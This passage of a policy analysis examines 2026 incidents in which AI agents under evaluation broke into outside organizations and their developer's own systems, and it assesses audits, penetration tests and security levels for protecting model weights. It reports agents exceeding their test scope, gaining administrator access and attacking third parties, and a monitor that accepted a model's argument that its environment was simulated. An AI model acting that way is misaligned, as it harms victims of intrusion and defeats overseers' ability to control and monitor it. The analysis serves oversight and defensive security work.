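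OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to send that message, depending on when in August it made the discovery. This is hard to reconcile with its chief global affairs officer's statement in October that OpenAI contacts an affected organization immediately once it is confident that it has found something. The choice of address is also odd, since OpenAI employs people whose job is to talk to governments.

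| Incident | When it began | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Wiki posts | May 2026 | Weeks before September | Not established | 4 September | Outside researchers |
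| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | Notice sent 10 September | Not established | Not established |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

### OpenAI's six reports and its deadlines

On 16 September, 12 days after the wiki story broke, OpenAI published its reporting procedure and the first six reports. Most of those incidents were milder than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced all six itself, though journalists and politicians were already asking what else it knew.

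Anthropic had said a week earlier, in its September assessment, that it was setting up a regular process with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it", but it gave no deadlines.

Six is small compared with the tens of thousands of cases that Axios reported were under review on 26 September. A case under review isn't necessarily an incident, since automated monitors raise many false alarms and one badly designed task can produce the same harmless trick thousands of times. But the figure shows that most decisions about disclosure are made during review. If there were 20,000 cases and only one in a thousand deserved a public report, there should be 20 reports, but outsiders couldn't tell if OpenAI's reviewers had picked only five.

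In November California filed a lawsuit alleging 80 incidents, which no court has established. The number may be compatible with OpenAI's much shorter list, because a lawyer might count every account or website that an agent touched, while a company might count a whole episode once. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could reveal the internal dates that voluntary reports tend to leave out.

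It isn't established whether OpenAI has kept its September deadlines since then. The first six reports don't show this, because OpenAI published them together with the procedure. To check a later report, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI's staff took up the case, which track they put it on and when the report was published. A case put on the shortest track on 16 September was due by 24 September, and one that needed a minor investigation was due by 2 October. Without the starting date, an outsider couldn't tell whether a report published in November was prompt or several weeks late.

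The lack of a known violation is therefore weak evidence of compliance. OpenAI could fix this by putting three dates at the top of each report: when the model acted, when an employee or monitor flagged it, and when reviewers chose a track. It already published much more precise times for the Hugging Face attack.

The deadlines also wouldn't have helped in the cases that mattered most to outsiders. The Hugging Face attack would have had no deadline because it involved a third party, and the Medicare access probably wouldn't have had one for the same reason. The procedure is also about telling the public, and a fixed time limit for telling the victim would have helped Australia more.

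### What the incidents revealed about security

Developers made some of their frankest public statements about their own defences in these reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the model. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it says this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

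OpenAI's agents got further into the company's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster and access to some of the keys that protect OpenAI's cloud services. The agents had compromised OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, and OpenAI deserves credit for describing this. It says the activity didn't affect customer data or the functioning of its products, but that assurance doesn't cover source code or model weights, which a foreign intelligence service would want.

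OpenAI was running the agents on its own machines, so they started with access that an outside hacker wouldn't have. Their position was more like that of a disgruntled employee, or an intruder who has already taken over one computer. But experts already worry about both, and if a developer's internal barriers fail to stop its own agents, it shouldn't be confident that those barriers would stop a skilled person in the same position.

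Both companies had records of what went wrong long before they understood them. Anthropic did not read the transcripts of its January incident, or at least did not recognize what they showed, for about seven months, because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. People at OpenAI looked at the alert on 27 June and identified the test that had caused it, but they decided to let the test run, and more logging would not have changed that decision.

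Automated readers help, but they have the same weakness as human ones. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type failed to flag the most worrying incident. Anthropic found that this monitor, too, had accepted the model's long argument that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the test is a generous one.

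None of the organizations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion either. Hugging Face did detect one, partly by using AI models to sort through its security data, but it is a technology company with specialists on hand.

All four incidents that Anthropic found occurred in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it for months. Other developers also depend on Irregular, so one mistake by the firm could expose several developers. Mercer reported that Irregular wouldn't say whether the same test had affected other AI companies.

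Only Irregular was in a position to know how far the problem had spread, but it may have promised its clients confidentiality, and it would be awkward for a supplier to announce its customers' accidents. A developer can use its contracts to require testing firms to notify every client that used a faulty test, and to allow the firms to say publicly how many clients were affected. Anthropic's new rules for partners cover isolation, monitoring and the instructions given to models, but as Anthropic describes them, they don't include a duty to warn other clients.

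### Two readings of the record

The summer of 2026 offers some evidence that voluntary disclosure works. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. That search uncovered break-ins that the victims had missed, and Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Preparing evidence for METR then brought the fourth incident to light. A confidential report to a regulator might have had the same effect, but only if the regulator had passed the warning on within days.

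The chain started with Hugging Face, though, which was a victim and hadn't developed the models that attacked it. The opposite reading is that outsiders keep having to disclose first: Hugging Face in July, the UK AI Security Institute in August and the researchers who found the wiki posts in September. On this view, developers disclose a break-in when they won't be able to keep it quiet much longer. The wiki posts are the strongest evidence for this view, because OpenAI knew about them and had recently promised to be open about the Hugging Face attack, but still waited until someone else had published.

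Anthropic's four incidents don't fit that reading, but they also don't show that most developers would behave as it did. Going first would have been harder for Anthropic, which had just watched a rival take the criticism for a more dramatic attack. Its July post lists ways its own incidents differed from that attack, most of them flattering to Anthropic.

Both readings concern developers' willingness to disclose, but in most of these incidents the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. Anthropic took more than six months to find the January incident and at most 39 days to announce it. It took about three months to find the earliest of the other three and six days to publish. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and one day to disclose the link. Even in the Medicare incident, at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI found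 out. A promise to disclose would have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure.

The first reading therefore seems more accurate about what a public report can achieve, and the second about what gets an initial report published. OpenAI's announcement was valuable mostly because other developers learned from it what to look for in records they already had.

That may not carry over to theft by people. A developer can search the transcript of a model's test months later, but a competent spy tries to leave as little evidence as possible. The embarrassment is also different, because a developer whose weights were stolen has nothing to advertise. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, it said in the same post that its models had "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to them.

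## What audit and penetration-test reports show about the strength of security

Audits and penetration tests can find a developer's weaknesses before someone exploits them, while incidents expose them afterward. But even if every developer released all of its reports, a careful reader would learn a lot about how these companies organize their security and little about which attackers they could stop.

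No major developer's full SOC 2 report appears to be public, so the best example is METR's, which is about 40 pages long. METR doesn't sell a frontier model, but its report follows the standard format, so a developer's would look much the same.

### METR's SOC 2 report

The first of the report's four parts is the accountant's opinion. Insight Assurance concluded that METR had described its testing platform properly and that, as of 1 August 2025, METR had designed its controls well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would keep its security commitments. The opinion depends on METR's controls working in practice and on Amazon's cloud division, which hosts the platform, applying its own controls. Insight Assurance did not test whether either condition was met.

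The second part is a one-page assertion by METR's management that the description is accurate and the design is suitable. It adds almost no information, but it makes METR responsible for the claims that the accountant examines.

The third part, METR's description of its system, is the most informative. METR names its suppliers, includes a diagram of its network, and explains how staff get and lose access. It reviews everyone's access each quarter, removes a departing employee's access within three days, and installs critical security patches within three days and others within seven. To protect its partners' secrets, it has used code names, kept information within particular teams, and deleted data quickly. Someone deciding whether to trust METR with an unreleased model would find much of this useful.

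In the fourth part, METR matches its controls to the accountants' criteria in 144 numbered entries. Only about 65 of these are different, and one, on scanning for vulnerabilities, appears eight times. Entries repeat because one control can help to meet several criteria, so the length of such a list is a poor guide to how much a company does.

The entries also vary in how much they reveal. The quarterly access review is specific enough to check. Another entry reads, in full, "System access restricted to authorized access only", which restates the goal without describing how METR achieves it. METR's description includes a three-day limit for critical patches, but the matching control mentions only routine maintenance and known vulnerabilities and gives no deadline.

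There is a larger gap between the third and fourth parts. METR lists regular penetration tests of its production systems among its commitments, but none of the 144 entries mentions one. METR may well commission them, since it also writes that it consults security firms to find vulnerabilities. But readers can't tell from the report who tests the platform, how often, or what they have found.

The scope leaves out developers' sandboxes (isolated areas for trying out code) and accounts that METR doesn't use for production. METR keeps development separate from production, which limits the danger. But intruders often look for a less protected system first, and the report doesn't show how well METR protects these sandboxes and accounts.

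Insight Assurance didn't examine Amazon's services either. METR relies on Amazon for the physical security of the data centres and the destruction of old equipment, and reads Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year. This division of work is sensible, because hundreds of accountants can't all inspect the same data centre. But someone who wants to assess all the security METR depends on needs at least two reports, and the second may refer to further suppliers.

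The accountant signed the report on 16 December, four and a half months after the date it describes. METR states that in the meantime it had no significant incidents but changed the main service it uses to run evaluations. The opinion therefore describes the platform as it was before that change.

METR's report is public, but its restricted-use clause lists seven subjects readers should understand, such as the limits of internal controls. Most of the report is fairly clear, though a newcomer could easily mistake "suitably designed" for "secure".

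### What a Type 2 report, an ISO certificate and a SOC 3 report would change

A Type 2 report would address the biggest gap in METR's report, because the accountant would check whether people followed the rules. For a report covering a year, the accountant might ask for the records of all four quarterly access reviews and check that METR had made the changes identified in them. If METR had skipped a review, the report would list an exception. The accountant could still give a clean opinion if they judged that the lapse didn't stop METR from keeping its commitments. A reader therefore needs the list of exceptions as well as the opinion.

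Accountants usually test a sample, which suits their purpose better than a security expert's. If a company fails to close 5% of departing employees' accounts on time and the accountant checks 25 departures at random, the chance of finding no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If the company had 300 departures and left just one account open, the accountant would have a one-in-12 chance of picking it. One late account in 300 is an excellent record by an accountant's standards, but a thief could still use that account to get in.

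An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate reveals less than either kind of SOC 2 report. It lists the company, the scope and the dates, but not the problems the certifier found. The statement of applicability is more useful. In it, the company states which of the standard's 93 controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. A reader could learn, for example, that a developer had excluded the controls on outsourced development. The statement doesn't show how well the remaining controls work, and companies don't have to publish it.

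METR published a commitment to regular penetration tests and a list of its controls, none of which mentions such a test. If it had published only a SOC 3 report, the public could have read the commitment but not the list, and so couldn't have noticed the omission.

### RAND's security levels

Accountants and certifiers start from the security measures a company has chosen. RAND researchers instead interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies, about how someone might steal a model's weights and who could do it.

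A study of AI model weight security found 38 distinct routes attackers could use to steal the weights. The routes fall into nine categories, most of which are listed in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*. They include running unauthorized code, stealing login details, getting into a building, tampering with suppliers, and bribing staff. Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

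RAND defined five security levels, each by the class of attacker it should stop. In their 2026 study of training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five classes of attacker and described the kinds of protection each level would need.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection needed for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Good industry practice |
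| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their ordinary operations | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the above, possibly with government help |

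Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. A developer can be at different levels for different assets, so a single rating for the whole company could mislead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

The scale is less exact than it looks. RAND's feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. RAND also chose where to divide a continuum of attackers into five classes. Even so, the scale addresses the question the public cares about, which is who could steal the model.

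### Why a clean SOC 2 opinion doesn't give a developer a security level

An accountant can examine a developer honestly and competently, give a clean opinion, and still have no idea which of RAND's levels it has reached. This follows from how the examination works:

1. The company writes its own security commitments. METR describes its commitments as "established internally".
2. The company decides which system the accountant will examine, and can leave out the places where it trains models or stores weights.
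3. The company picks the controls that it thinks will satisfy the general criteria.
4. The accountant judges whether those controls give reasonable assurance that the company will keep its commitments for that system.

None of these steps requires anyone to name an attacker. For example, one criterion calls for measures against "threats from sources outside its system boundaries". METR meets it with seven controls, including firewalls, intrusion detection and encrypted connections. A company worried about amateur hackers could list much the same controls as one worried about a foreign intelligence agency, and both could pass.

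The second step matters most for weights. A developer may protect its public product well but leave its training systems, weight storage or internal code exposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "boundary mismatch". An accurate audit of the product could still mislead readers about the company's security, because someone who steals the weights can ignore all of the product's safeguards.

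The names of controls in a report are too vague to show which of RAND's levels they meet. METR sorts its data into four categories, divides its network into segments and reviews its important suppliers every year. All three resemble level 3 measures, but the network control concerns customer data, and a yearly review of a supplier could mean anything from reading a certificate to inspecting its source code. A reader can't tell from these entries whether METR's protection would stop organized criminals or only slow them down.

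A clean Type 2 opinion is modest evidence that a company has basic security in place, if the examination covered the systems that hold the weights. Many of the controls in METR's report are basic ones that the first two levels require. A poor result on those systems would be strong evidence of weak security, because a company that can't remove former employees' accounts on time is unlikely to stop professional hackers.

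A developer could also write a more demanding commitment, such as a promise that its controls protect unreleased weights against organized criminals and insiders, and ask the accountant to examine the design against that promise. The format of a SOC 2 report doesn't seem to rule this out. The public would then learn much more from the opinion. But the accountant would need security experts, and might refuse, since nobody has agreed on what evidence would be enough.

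### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

No independent assessor appears to have published a security level for any named developer. The nearest thing to a current estimate comes from a July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They name no company and don't say that they checked. They also think companies could probably begin work on level 3 now, but that is a judgement about feasibility and doesn't show that any company has begun.

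Ratings of safety frameworks don't show how strong a developer's security is either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, which include measures to prevent the theft of models. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 51%. But the researchers scored written commitments, which they warn may not match what companies do, so a developer with excellent defences and a vague framework would score badly.

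Incidents sometimes give firmer evidence, though usually about only one system. In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code in only a couple of days, so that code probably did not have level 3 protection at the time. The incident provides little evidence about the security of OpenAI's weights, which the company probably keeps elsewhere, and none about its rivals' security.

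Based on the little public evidence available, the best guess is that the leading developers have most basic security measures in place and that their protection against organized criminals and insiders is uneven. Nothing public shows that any of them could stop a determined state. A developer that disagrees could easily publish better evidence.

### Why "no critical findings" can mean very little

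A penetration test comes closer to answering RAND's question because testers attack the system. Brundage and colleagues value these tests because testers look for unexpected failures and combine several subtle weaknesses, which an auditor with a checklist wouldn't do. A summary that reports only that the testers found nothing critical omits most of what makes the test informative.

Two developers could publish that sentence after very different tests. The first might give two testers a week to attack its public website from the internet, with no account and no source code. The second might give five testers eight weeks, an ordinary researcher's laptop and login, and permission to target the stored weights. The first test would take 10 person-days and the second 200. For comparison, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a single WhatsApp feature.

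A clean result should reassure a reader more if the testers were likely to find any serious problem that existed. Suppose there was a 40% chance, before either test, that the developer had a serious weakness. A clean result lowers that chance to about 35% if the short test would have found the weakness one time in five, and to about 12% if the long test would have found it four times in five. These numbers are invented, but real differences between tests may well be as large. The short test also didn't cover the systems that hold the weights, so its result is little evidence of how secure those systems are.

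The testers' starting access matters because some attackers start from inside. A test from the internet shows how hard it is to get in, while a test that starts with an employee's account shows how far someone could get after tricking or bribing that employee. The second test is probably more important for protecting model weights. Strong defenses against outside attackers aren't enough, since OpenAI's own agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters by July 2026.

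Exclusions can matter just as much. Testers rarely have permission to bribe staff, break into offices or hack suppliers, though all of these are on RAND's list. The exclusions are usually reasonable, since a company can't authorize an attack on someone else's network, and few would want testers to threaten their employees. But a thief can still use the excluded methods, so a developer that reports a clean test should name the categories of attack that the testers didn't try.

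Counting findings by severity can also understate the risk, because testers normally rate each flaw separately. Three medium-severity flaws may together give testers access to the model weights, but the count would still show no critical findings. It would be more useful to know whether the testers reached their target, how long it took, and whether the security team noticed.

Even an excellent penetration test provides only limited evidence of security against a state. Commercial testers have weeks or months and must obey the law, while a state agency may have years, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, and people inside the company or its suppliers. If good testers start with an employee's access and fail to reach the model weights in two months, that is decent evidence of protection against criminals. To assess security at the top two levels, a reader would have to rely mostly on the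 system's design and on the judgement of people who know what states can do.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers but doesn't carry them out. He and his colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

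| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Internal records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
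| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would become so by mid-year. They hoped for AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced.

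The public would learn only a little about weight security from audits at the lower levels. At AAL-1, the auditor concentrates on one AI system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor should catch basic failures of security controls and notice when staff ignore written policy, which would be an improvement on a SOC 2 report about a product. Auditors would directly check every important part of the company's information security only at AAL-3. No published audit of a developer's weight security at AAL-2 or above has turned up. The assessors that OpenAI took on in November study how its models behave instead.

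The AALs also differ from RAND's levels because they measure an auditor's confidence in a conclusion rather than the strength of a company's security. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is terrible, or have low confidence in a finding that it is excellent. An outsider needs both measurements. A statement such as "The developer's weights have level 3 protection, and we conclude this with moderate assurance" would tell the public more than any certificate that developers now display.

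Auditors at the higher levels also have to establish that nobody has hidden anything from them, which is very hard. Brundage and colleagues mention that an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors might find evidence of a secret training run in records of how the company uses its computers, but they wouldn't necessarily find evidence of a copied file there.

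*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a short commentary on the proposal, objects that AVERI doesn't say who will perform the audits or on what basis, and argues that the companies being audited must not fund them. This is only partly fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest several kinds of auditor, from accounting firms to penetration testers, and want progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay auditors. At AAL-3, they would forbid payment by the audited company. But they leave the payment model open, and at lower levels the company could still hire and pay its own auditor.

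Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems and could benefit if audits became routine. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though these contributors are also among the people who know best what an outsider can find out. The cost shouldn't deter a large developer, since a $1 million audit would be about 1.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

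Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and some regulators, and publishing a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the company changes something important, which would have been useful in METR's case.

They seem undecided about whether companies should disclose scope. They want every public summary to describe it, but they write in a footnote that such details "would often not be appropriate to disclose publicly". A company can satisfy both concerns by naming kinds of system, such as "storage for unreleased weights", without naming servers.

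### The facts that a redacted report must keep

The earlier list of what a redacted penetration-test report should keep also applies to audits, with some additions. The table gives the full list and shows which items METR's report includes. A Type 1 examination is not designed to provide all of them.

| Fact to keep | METR's report |
|---|---|
| Which assets and kinds of system the assessor examined, and which the company excluded and why | Lists both, but gives no reasons for the exclusions |
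| Who chose the scope, who paid, and whether the company refused any request for access | METR chose the system and the criteria; no details of payment or refusals |
| The class of attacker that the protection should stop | Names none |
| The kinds of attack that the assessor tried or considered, and those left out | No attacks |
| The assessor's starting access and the person-days spent | Doesn't give them |
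| The dates covered, and whether the assessor tested the controls in operation | One date; design only |
| Exceptions and serious findings, with the rating scale explained and the open ones described in general terms | Lists none |
| Whether testers reached the most valuable assets, and whether staff noticed | No test |
| Suppliers whose security the assessor took on trust | Names Amazon's cloud division |
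| Important changes since the assessment, and the changes that would make its conclusions out of date | Gives one change; sets no expiry |
| How confident the assessor is, and whether the redactions alter the overall picture | "Reasonable assurance" about design; no visible redactions |
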